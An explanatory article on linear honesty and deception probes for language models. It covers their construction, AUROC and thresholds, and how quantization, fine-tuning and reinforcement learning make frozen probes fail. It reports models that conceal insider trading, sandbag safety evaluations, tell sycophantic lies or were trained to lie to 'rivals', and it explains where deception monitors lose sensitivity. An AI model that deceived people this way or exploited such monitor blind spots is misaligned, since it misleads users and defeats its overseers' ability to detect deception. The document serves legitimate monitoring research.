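# How routine training changes affect honesty probes in language models

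## What is an honesty probe, and why might ordinary training break it?

An honesty probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and estimates whether the model is being honest. The term covers both truth probes, which tell true statements from false ones, and deception probes, which tell honest responses from deceptive ones. The two overlap a good deal, but a model can also mislead people without stating anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found this with some of the three open models it studied. There is no obvious reason why a truth probe would flag such a response.

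Developers are interested in probes because a deceptive model's text may show no sign of deception. Probes also take little compute, because the model already computes its activations and the probe adds little more than a weighted sum. But a developer fits a probe to one version of a model, then may compress the model, fine-tune it, train it on human preferences or train it to reason. Developers make these changes for reasons unrelated to the probe, and the probe may no longer work afterwards.

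### What a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads that vector and adds its result to it. Much of the evidence on deception probes comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each residual stream vector. The vectors a model computes at each layer and token position are called its activations.

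Building a probe requires choosing a layer and which tokens to read. The truth probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) read the residual stream at the final token, because information in these models flows only forwards through the text, so the last position can draw on all of it. Many deception probes instead average over the tokens of the response. A probe's accuracy depends on where it reads. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), truth probes read individual attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, and at many heads they did no better than chance.

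### How to build one

Linear probes began in image recognition. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio trained simple classifiers on the activations of vision networks, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell applied the technique to the truthfulness of language models. The method has changed little since then.

The developer first collects examples with labels, say $y = 1$ for deceptive and $y = 0$ for honest. The model then processes each example while the developer records the activation $h$ at the chosen layer. The probe gives each activation a score,

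$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ is a vector of weights, one for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, converts the score into a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ and looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The sum penalises confident mistakes. The last term keeps the weights small, which matters when $h$ has thousands of entries and the training set has a few hundred examples. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. A cruder alternative, the mass-mean probe, skips the optimisation and takes $w$ to be the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes both probes among its baselines.

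### AUROC and thresholds

A deception probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank the responses backwards. Suppose a probe scores four deceptive responses 3.1, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.4, and five honest responses 1.9, 0.2, −0.3, −0.8 and −1.5. The deceptive response has the higher score in 18 of the 20 possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest response, so the AUROC is 18/20, or 0.90.

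A working monitor also needs a decision threshold, the score above which it flags a response. With a threshold of 2.0, the probe in the example flags no honest responses and catches two of the four deceptive ones, a recall of 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches all four but also flags one honest response in five. Developers usually fix the false positive rate first, often at 1%, and report the recall at that rate. Even at 1%, a popular product would produce ten thousand false alarms for every million honest conversations.

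A high AUROC does not guarantee useful recall at a strict false positive rate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) replayed transcripts of tool-using agents through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and trained linear probes to detect deceptive reports to the user. They report an AUROC of 0.979, but recall of only 18.9% at a 1% false positive rate and 56.8% at 2%. A few honest transcripts with very high scores barely lower the AUROC, but they can raise a strict threshold above the scores of most deceptive transcripts.

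### A deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct

The best-known deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They built two training sets. In the first, the developer supplies a factual statement as the model's response and pairs it with two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The probe is trained without the last five tokens of each statement. In an example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the training text stops at "The blue whale is the...", before the statement turns out true or false. This should make the probe respond to the model's intent rather than the content of the sentence. The second training set consists of short role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the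 truth or to deceive someone.

Despite its simple training data, the probe achieved AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 in more realistic settings, where Llama concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, the probe detected 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called the approach promising but judged its performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". Later work supports their caution. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute and found that the released code didn't match the published method. The code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the chat samples, whereas the published method used one average score per response. Setting the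 threshold as published reduced recall on the role-playing test set from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the ranking results stand, but the recall figures look much less reliable.

### Probes can fail on an unchanged model

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, and honesty is rarely the only difference between them. In an early example of this problem, Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes of the Azaria and Mitchell type misclassified simple negations of statements they had been trained on.

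The instruction-pair probe has a similar problem. Natarajan and colleagues trained it on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten deception datasets, where its mean AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.374, worse than guessing, on questions where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it has learned. Yet probes trained on examples from the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore held enough information to separate the classes, but the instruction-pair probe had learned to use the wrong part of it.

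A 2026 test on five open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters found that probes transferred poorly between datasets. It used the insider-trading, role-playing and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) data from the Llama work, training a probe on each dataset and trying it on the other two. The mean AUROC was about 0.9 within a dataset but 0.468 across datasets, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance. In all five models, probes trained on role-playing tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than sandbagging ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The small models were given text written by the 70-billion-parameter model, so these are not quite tests on their own lies, and they do not overturn the results on the larger model.

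But the probe also fails in some tests on the larger model. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and in the role of, for example, a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The instruction-pair probe separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But every false answer in that test followed a persona prompt, so the system prompt alone was enough to identify the false answers. When the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt, the AUROC dropped to 0.438. They suspected that the probe was partly tracking obedience to instructions. In a separate test, where the wrong answer obeyed a formatting rule and the right answer broke it, the probe scored 0.170.

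Truth probes have the same problem. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), also working with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, found that probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. But their AUROC was about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports a similar result for deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Restricting the probe's input to a few well-chosen directions of variation in the training activations made it perform nearly as well on new datasets as probes trained on those datasets. When a probe transfers poorly, the activations often still contain a usable signal that the probe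 wasn't fitted to pick up.

Detectors with far more capacity than a linear probe can still have this problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect whether a transcript contained a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but plateaued at 0.70 to 0.75 on held-out types.

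Deception probes sometimes transfer from one kind of lie to another. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on lies the model was instructed to tell reached an AUROC of 0.918 on lies it told unprompted, and the reverse transfer reached 0.999. Both datasets put a scenario and a stated fact in the system prompt, and this shared format probably helped.

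A probe that fails on an updated model may have been failing before the update, so its failure alone doesn't show that training broke it. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour or a belief, such as a conviction about the user's gender, and fitted new deception probes to each. The instruction-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, with 0.5 as chance) of 0.52 on these models, against 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies. But the same kind of probe scored 0.50 when they prompted an unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B to hide what it knew about the user's gender, so it failed on this sort of lie even without fine-tuning. A different probe, which reads the activations where the model answers the question "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted version and a median of 0.65 on the trained models. Fine-tuning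 is much more likely to be the cause of that drop.

### What changes when training continues

If a probe works on one checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights), further training changes those weights, so the activation for the same text moves from $h$ to $h + \Delta h$ and the probe's score changes by $w \cdot \Delta h$. The training loss depends on the model's outputs and doesn't include $w$ or $b$, so it doesn't directly prevent the activations from shifting along the probe's direction, $w$. Training *against* a probe differs because the loss or reward includes the probe's score, so training rewards the model for evading the probe.

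The probe may still work after training despite the missing term. The update may be small, or may push the activations in directions that the probe ignores. Later layers may also depend on the probe's direction, in which case moving it would damage the model's outputs unless those layers changed too. Marks and Tegmark looked for this dependence in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) by adding a truth probe's direction to the activations of false statements and checking whether the model then labelled them true. But a probe can read a direction that the model doesn't rely on to answer correctly. Ying and colleagues, for example, found that pushing activations along their most general truth direction slightly worsened the model's answers.

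At least one result supports this worry. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the mean AUROC of deception probes across four models fell to 0.376 on data from outside the training domain, after reinforcement learning that never optimised against the probe. Jayabahu also warns that a score below chance does not by itself show that the model has lost the information. To check whether it has, a developer can compare a frozen probe with a refit probe. A frozen probe is the old probe applied unchanged to the new version of the model, and a refit probe is trained afresh on the new version's activations. A frozen probe that has lost accuracy because the model changed is called a stale probe.

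The routine changes in question are these:

- Quantization stores the model's numbers at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. A light version, LoRA, trains only a small low-rank addition to the weights, and QLoRA does so on a quantized model.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model toward responses that people prefer.
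- Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) has a program grade the answers, for instance by checking a sum or running some code. One common algorithm, GRPO, scores each sampled answer against the average of its group.
- Reasoning training teaches the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers.
- Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.
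- A new architecture changes the design of the network itself. If its residual stream has a different number of entries, the old $w$ does not even have the right length.

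## In what ways can a probe fail, and how can they be told apart?

After an update, a frozen probe can perform worse for at least five reasons. A developer needs to know which one applies, because some failures take minutes to repair, others can't be repaired at the layer the probe reads, and in one case nothing is wrong with the probe.

In the mildest failure, the update shifts every response's score by about the same amount. Deceptive responses still score higher than honest ones, but the probe flags too many or too few responses until the developer sets a new decision threshold.

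An update can also rotate the direction that separates honest from deceptive activations. The two groups stay as far apart as before, but the old weights $w$ pick up only part of the difference. Fitting a new probe recovers all of it. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning may cause this kind of drift.

A weakened or lost signal is a more serious failure. The model may stop computing the distinction at the layer the probe reads, or represent it so weakly that other variation obscures it. No choice of probe threshold or weights at that layer will then restore the old accuracy.

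A probe can fail because it learned to track a property that coincided with truth in its training examples, rather than honesty, and the two no longer coincide. In the tests by von Klinski and colleagues, for example, persona prompts indicated which answers were false. Refitting the probe on more examples of the same kind doesn't fix this, so the developer needs examples in which the property and truth don't coincide.

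The remaining possibility is that the model's belief has changed and the probe is reading it correctly. If training makes a model believe a false statement, a working truth probe should score that statement as true, which will count as an error if the probe is graded against the facts. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) relies on this behaviour to measure trained-in beliefs with a frozen truth probe.

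### A worked example

A simple geometric example shows how these failures affect the usual measurements. Suppose the average honest and deceptive activations lie 3 units apart, and individual activations scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction ("round" noise). Let $u$ be the direction from the honest average to the deceptive one, and let the frozen probe read along a unit vector $w$ at an angle $\theta$ to $u$.

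Along $w$, the two averages are only $3\cos\theta$ apart. The noise still has a standard deviation of 1, so this distance is also the probe's sensitivity, d′. Now take one deceptive and one honest response at random and subtract the honest score from the deceptive one. The difference has a mean of $3\cos\theta$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, because the variances of two independent scores add. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

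$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

Before the update, the probe is aligned with $u$, so $\cos\theta = 1$ and the AUROC is $\Phi(2.12)$, or 0.983. Suppose the developer sets the threshold halfway between the average scores for honest and deceptive responses. The average deceptive response then scores 1.5 above the threshold, and the probe catches 93% of deceptive responses while flagging 7% of honest ones.

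If an update moves the scores of both classes by 1.5 toward "honest", the responses keep the same ranking and the AUROC stays at 0.983. But the average deceptive response now scores exactly at the old threshold, so recall falls to 50%. Recall falls further with a stricter threshold. One set for a 1% false positive rate would catch 75% of deceptive responses before the shift and 20% after it.

If the update instead rotates $u$ until its cosine with the probe is 0.45, the separation along the probe drops from 3 to 1.35 and the frozen probe's AUROC drops to 0.83. Refitting the probe aligns it with the new direction and restores the AUROC to 0.983. If the direction stays the same but the separation shrinks from 3 to 1, the frozen and refit probes both have an AUROC of 0.76, because there is no better direction.

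When a model's beliefs change, the effect on a probe's AUROC depends on how responses are labeled. If the developer labels a response as deceptive whenever it contradicts the facts, and the model has come to believe one in five of the falsehoods it tells, it tells those falsehoods sincerely and their activations fall among the honest ones. Both the frozen and refit probes then have an AUROC of $0.8 \times 0.983 + 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 0.89, against the developer's labels.

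| What happened | Frozen AUROC | Refit AUROC | Recall at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.983 | 0.983 | 93% |
| Both classes shifted by 1.5 toward "honest" | 0.983 | 0.983 | 50% |
| Direction rotated to a cosine of 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.983 | 75% |
| Separation shrank from 3 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 69% |
| One in five "deceptive" responses became sincere | 0.89 | 0.89 | 76% |
| Probe had tracked a coincident property | Anything from 0 to 1 | Depends on the refit examples | Unpredictable |

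(The recall figures for rotation and shrinkage assume that the midpoint between the classes stays where it was.)

If recall falls but the frozen probe's AUROC holds steady, that suggests a shifted threshold. A fall in the frozen probe's AUROC that refitting reverses suggests a rotation. If the AUROC falls for both the frozen and refit probes, the signal may have weakened, but a change of belief produces the same pattern. To tell these two apart, the developer has to find out what the model now believes. Recall is a poor guide to how serious a failure is, since the shifted threshold has the lowest recall in the table but is the easiest failure to fix.

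### Shifts and rotations in real models

Probes for harmful prompts can also fail through a shifted threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to a later version of the model. When Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 replaced v0.1, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the drop in recall.

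The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons, at least halved in one (the Mistral case) and stayed between those limits in seven. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came in another comparison, where the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B replaced its base model, yet AUROC fell by less than 0.006. In nine comparisons, including that one, Shire and Kim computed a new threshold from stored benign prompts and brought the false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. They also refitted probes on updated models, but this changed AUROC by a median of only 0.002 because the probes had lost very little ranking ability.

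In real shifts, unlike the worked example, the spread of the scores changes as well as their average. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate lies far out in the tail of the benign scores, so the rate depends heavily on their spread. If the standard deviation of normally distributed benign scores grows by a fifth, a 1% false positive rate becomes 2.6%. Shire and Kim looked at 120 combinations of update, dataset and layer in which the false positive rate had clearly changed. The change in the average score alone accounted for the new rate, to within a factor of 1.5, in 32 of them. Including the change in standard deviation raised that number to 103.

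Resetting a probe's threshold helps much less when its signal has weakened than when its scores have shifted uniformly. Shire and Kim cite a test by Varshney on constructed scores, in which resetting the threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a uniform shift but less than half of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) provides the best evidence here for rotation. Duan studied probes for four safety properties, including harmful requests and private data, but not honesty. In 42 cases, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen probes had lost. The information had mostly survived, but the frozen probes no longer detected it well. The signal may still have weakened in some individual cases, which a median would not show.

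It would be convenient to skip the accuracy tests and measure the angle between the old probe and a refit one. But angle determines AUROC in the worked example only because the noise is round. If $\delta$ is the difference between the class averages and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the activations of each class vary in every direction, the formula becomes

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{2\, w^{\top} \Sigma\, w}}\right).$$

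Turning the probe by 60° lowers its AUROC from 0.983 to 0.856 when the noise is equal in all directions. The same turn toward a direction in which the activations hardly vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1, lowers it only to 0.982. But a turn of just 10° toward a very noisy direction, with a standard deviation of 10, lowers it to 0.852. According to Shire and Kim, Tsatsos also found in practice that the angle between two models' safety directions was a poor guide to whether an old probe still worked.

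An update can also rotate and weaken a signal at once. In the worked example, a separation of 2 and a cosine of 0.6 would give a frozen AUROC of 0.80 and a refit AUROC of 0.92. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a similar pattern with a probe unrelated to honesty. Their prompts pair several entities with tasks and then ask for one entity's task, and the probe reads the right answer from the activations. As reinforcement learning on code progressed, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of refit probes fell only to 0.792.

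Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing the 0.072 that refitting could not recover to information loss and the rest to rotation. The gap shows that the old probe had become less compatible with the model, but not how much of the damage came from rotation and how much from loss. A refit probe can also fall short for reasons other than information loss. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that low probe accuracy may mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to read it. A linear probe, for example, misses anything the model has stored in a form that no weighted sum can pick out.

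### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A deeper problem with comparing frozen and refit probes is that the result depends on the examples the developer uses for refitting. Jayabahu showed this with a small game in which the truth is always known.

In each trial, the system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is 1. The user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. A model that plays well tells allies the truth and gives rivals the opposite value. The model answers with a single letter, using a code in the prompt that assigns one letter to 0 and another to 1. The code changes with each prompt so that the letter alone doesn't reliably reveal the bit.

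Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game with reinforcement learning. The model gained 1 point for a truthful answer to an ally and lost 1 for a false answer. With a rival, it gained 1.5 points for a false answer and lost 2 for a truthful answer. After each of three training runs, the model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation and told allies the truth almost every time.

Suppose a developer wants a truth probe for this model but has not yet caught it lying, so they fit the probe on ally trials, where the model answers truthfully. On every ally trial, the true bit equals the answer that the task prescribes. Logistic regression receives only activations and labels, so it returns the same $w$ and $b$ whether the labels are described as true bits or as prescribed answers. The result could equally be called a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement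 between labels *perfect aliasing*.

The two descriptions make opposite predictions about rivals, because there the prescribed answer is always the reverse of the truth. A rival trial labelled 1 for truth is labelled 0 for the prescribed answer, so every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly under one description is ranked wrongly under the other. Ties count half to each, and therefore

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1.$$

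This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model and layer. Jayabahu's measurements match it to within rounding error, which confirms that the code works but provides no evidence about language models.

At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had a mean AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. It ranked the rival trials almost perfectly in reverse, whereas the AUROC would have been near 0.5 if the signal had disappeared. When the probe was scored against the prescribed answer instead of the truth, its AUROC was 0.994.

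Jayabahu then fitted a probe on ally and rival trials together, so that the true bit and the prescribed answer no longer always matched in training. On the same activations from the held-out rival trials, this mixed-fit probe scored 1.000 in all three training runs. Its weights had a cosine of about 0.53 with the ally-fit probe's weights at the final layer, so it was not just the ally-fit probe with its sign reversed, which would have given a cosine of −1.

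Failure also depended on the layer. The ally-fit probe ranked truth correctly in the middle layers and failed only in later ones. In the run Jayabahu describes most fully, its AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26 and had fallen to zero by layer 29 of 42. Mallen and colleagues had found a similar pattern in models fine-tuned to give wrong answers in certain contexts. In those contexts, probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say.

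Identical labels make the reversal possible but do not guarantee it. Under the same rewards, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. That answer was wrong about half the time, so the models lied that often. Their probes fit on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969, respectively, for truth on rival trials.

The problem also appeared in earlier work that Jayabahu cites. Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixed truth with a second signal, which depended on whether the statement contained a negation. Adding negated statements to the training data separated the two signals.

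When a developer uses the table above, the diagnosis can depend on which examples they choose for refitting the probe. Suppose an old probe has failed on rival trials. If the developer refits it on ally trials alone, the new probe would also fail on rival trials, and the table would suggest that the signal was gone. If they refit it on both kinds of trial, the new probe would succeed, and the table would suggest a rotation, even though the activations are the same in both cases.

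### Frozen and refit probes can disagree without any training

Jayabahu found a related problem in a model whose weights never changed. Llama-3.1-8B played a simpler version of the game, in which it answered with the digit itself, under a system prompt with instructions on how to treat rivals. The prompt had 15 versions, ranging from a gentle hint to an emphatic order to lie. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference version and froze it, then fitted a new probe on ally trials under each of the other 14.

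The refit probes' AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Two prompts produced almost the same rate of lying, 80.3% and 80.5%, but their refit probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. The frozen probe scored at least 0.875 on every prompt, which suggests that the change of wording did not reverse the model's representation of truth, as the refit scores alone would suggest.

On the prompt with the widest gap, the refit probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual validation test, on new examples similar to the training data, did not reveal that the refit probe would fail.

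A frozen probe can also fail where refitted probes succeed. In another version of the game, the prompt doesn't state the bit, so the model must work it out by comparing two quantities. Jayabahu applied a mixed-fit probe trained on stated bits, unchanged, to a Gemma-2-9B model playing this version. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the two kinds of probe were tested on different sets of trials and this model lied to rivals only 23.5% of the time. Even so, the result means we can't simply trust the frozen probe over the refitted one.

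Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting both scores, and fitting truth probes on truthful and deceptive contexts together where labelled examples exist. That last condition is demanding, because a developer who already has labelled examples of a model's lies has solved much of the problem the probe was meant to solve.

### How far the game's results extend

The main limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit. A probe that recovers the bit with an AUROC of 1.000 may be reading a copy carried forward from the prompt rather than a belief or inference. The mixed-fit probe could read the stated bit by layer 4 of 42, where one would expect a copy.

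The version with an inferred bit partly addresses this. A typical prompt says that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Other prompts reverse the rule, so the answer depends on both the sizes and the rule. In a Gemma-2-9B model that Jayabahu had instructed to lie to rivals, separate probes could read the sizes and the rule perfectly at layers 8 and 16, but the mixed-fit truth probe was at chance at those layers and reached 1.000 by layer 24. The delay suggests that the model computes the bit partway through the network, although it doesn't show how. Three attempts to use reinforcement learning to train models to lie selectively about an inferred bit failed, so the main result has not been reproduced without a stated bit.

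The mixed-fit probe also had more training data than the ally-fit probe, with 700 trials instead of about 350. Roughly half of the 700 were labelled rival trials. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal amounts of data, so the result shows that the bit was recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from breaking the coincidence between labels.

The game also involves one-letter answers, which are very different from the extended deception a real monitor would need to detect. Jayabahu does not claim that perfect aliasing explains the below-chance scores other researchers have reported.

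### Information a probe can read, and information the model uses

Even a perfect refit probe shows only that the information is *decodable*, meaning that a classifier can extract it from the activations. The model may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of information that remains from an earlier stage of processing but that later layers never use.

A probe's reliance on leftover information may not matter for a monitor, because a developer can still use that information to flag lies if it reliably separates them from honest answers. It matters more for the claim that the model knows it is lying and acts on that knowledge.

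Comparing a probe with the model's final answer can mislead here as well. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model's last activation contain $Z$ exactly. Suppose the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of $Z - 2$. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the activation is right every time the model is wrong, so it looks as if the model lost the answer between the activation and the output. But the second score alone determines $Z$, so the information did reach the scores. The model's readout, the step that turns scores into an answer, failed to use it.

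A researcher can test whether a model uses a direction by adding it to the activations (steering), as Marks and Tegmark did, or removing it (ablation), and checking whether the answers change. Jayabahu steered with both kinds of probe, and the more accurate truth probe, the mixed-fit one, had less influence. In the Gemma-2-9B model instructed to lie, on trials where the bit was 1, steering at layer 32 with the ally-fit direction varied the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93%. The mixed-fit direction varied it only between 37% and 52%. In the model trained by reinforcement learning, which lied to rivals every time, the mixed-fit direction never made more than 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

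The steering results are also ambiguous, because Jayabahu added the same steering vector on every trial, whatever the bit was. A direction that biases the model toward answering "1" will produce more true answers when the bit is 1, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent truth.

Ablation is no easier to interpret. When Jayabahu removed the probe's direction, the model's answers did not change, but a new probe fitted to the ablated activations still recovered the bit perfectly. The information was still there, so the unchanged answers did not show that the model had no use for it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes the opposite outcome in a network trained on nested brackets. Removing the probe's direction reduced the network's accuracy on the task by almost a third, yet a refit probe performed exactly as well as before. The drop in accuracy could not show that the network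 needed the probed information, because the ablation had not removed it. In both experiments, only refitting the probe after the ablation exposed the problem.

A probe usually mixes directions that the model uses with others that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates them with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many individual features. The paper ranks the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer much more often than removing the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe.

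A model can also use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions affected the model's count, even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the same positions, but changing those activations no longer affected the output.

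The way a developer fits a probe affects which directions it picks up. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that linear regression without a penalty on large weights can predict a quantity accurately while relying on directions that have little effect on the network. This happened in a toy model even when the training data covered every possible input. Reading a direction in which activations barely vary takes large weights, so a penalty like the $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ term in logistic regression steers the probe toward directions with more variation. In those experiments, these were largely directions that the network used. The paper recommends choosing the penalty's strength by testing how well interventions along the probe's direction work, rather than by accuracy alone. Probes chosen this way may also survive later training better, but the experiments did not test that.

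## Do quantization and small fine-tuning updates break a probe, and can it be repaired?

Quantizing a model to 8 or 4 bits seems to do little harm to a frozen probe's ranking, while light fine-tuning often does a lot. Duan benchmarked both kinds of update and found that AUROC fell sharply in 1.9% of the quantization tests, 43% of the LoRA tests and 54% of the QLoRA tests. In a follow-up experiment, Duan repaired every damaged probe without using new labels. None of the four properties Duan probed was truth or deception, so the results are only indirect evidence about honesty probes.

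### What these updates do to weights and activations

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices that its layers multiply by the activations. Developers usually keep each weight as a 16-bit number. To quantize a matrix to 8 bits, they pick a scale for each row, divide the row's weights by that scale and round the results to whole numbers. Common 8-bit tools, according to *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026), set the scale $s_j$ of row $j$ to the row's largest absolute weight divided by 127. When the model runs, it replaces each weight $W_{jk}$ with

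$$\hat{W}_{jk} = s_j \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{W_{jk}}{s_j}\right), \qquad s_j = \frac{\max |W_j|}{127}.$$

Suppose the largest weight in a row is 0.635, which gives a scale of 0.005. A weight of 0.1234 is stored as 25, which represents 0.125, an error of 0.0016. In the simplest 4-bit version, the whole numbers run only from −7 to 7, so the scale is 0.0907. The same weight is stored as 1, which represents 0.0907, an error of 0.033.

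Practical 4-bit methods do better than this. They give each small block of weights its own scale, and the popular NF4 format places its 16 levels closer together near zero, where most weights lie. GPTQ and AWQ use a small sample of text to choose a rounding that does less damage. W8A8 stores both the weights and the activations entering each multiplication at 8 bits.

If $E$ is the matrix of rounding errors, a layer that used to compute $Wx$ now computes $(W + E)x = Wx + Ex$. Its output therefore changes by $Ex$, plus the effect of any errors in $x$ from earlier layers. Some rounding errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel when the layer adds up thousands of products.

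LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $C$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, BC.$$

Here $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the change. With $r = 16$ and a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, $B$ has 16 columns and $C$ has 16 rows, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The low rank confines the change in the matrix's output to 16 directions but does not limit how far the output moves along them. Those directions are also learned for their effect on the model's answers, so the outputs for similar prompts tend to move the same way.

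*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compared two LoRA fine-tunes trained on random subsets of data, with no intended difference between them. Each fine-tune shifted activations so consistently that a probe could distinguish the two models with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward, in all five architectures tested. An honesty probe could still work on both models, since the shifts may lie in directions it doesn't use.

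A developer can keep $B$ and $C$ separate and add their contribution each time the model runs, or merge them by computing $W'$ once and storing it. The activations are the same either way, apart from rounding. QLoRA quantizes $W$, usually to NF4, and then trains $B$ and $C$ on top of the quantized weights. The resulting weights are $W + E + \frac{\alpha}{r}BC$, which include both the rounding error $E$ and the trained change $\frac{\alpha}{r}BC$.

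### Duan's benchmark

Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and monitored four properties:

- **Harmful requests**, using labels from the public dataset WildGuardMix.
- **Private data**, meaning whether the text contains personal information.
- **Refusal-compliance**, which separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, using the test set XSTest.
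- **High stakes**, which uses synthetic templates with matched low-stakes and high-stakes versions.

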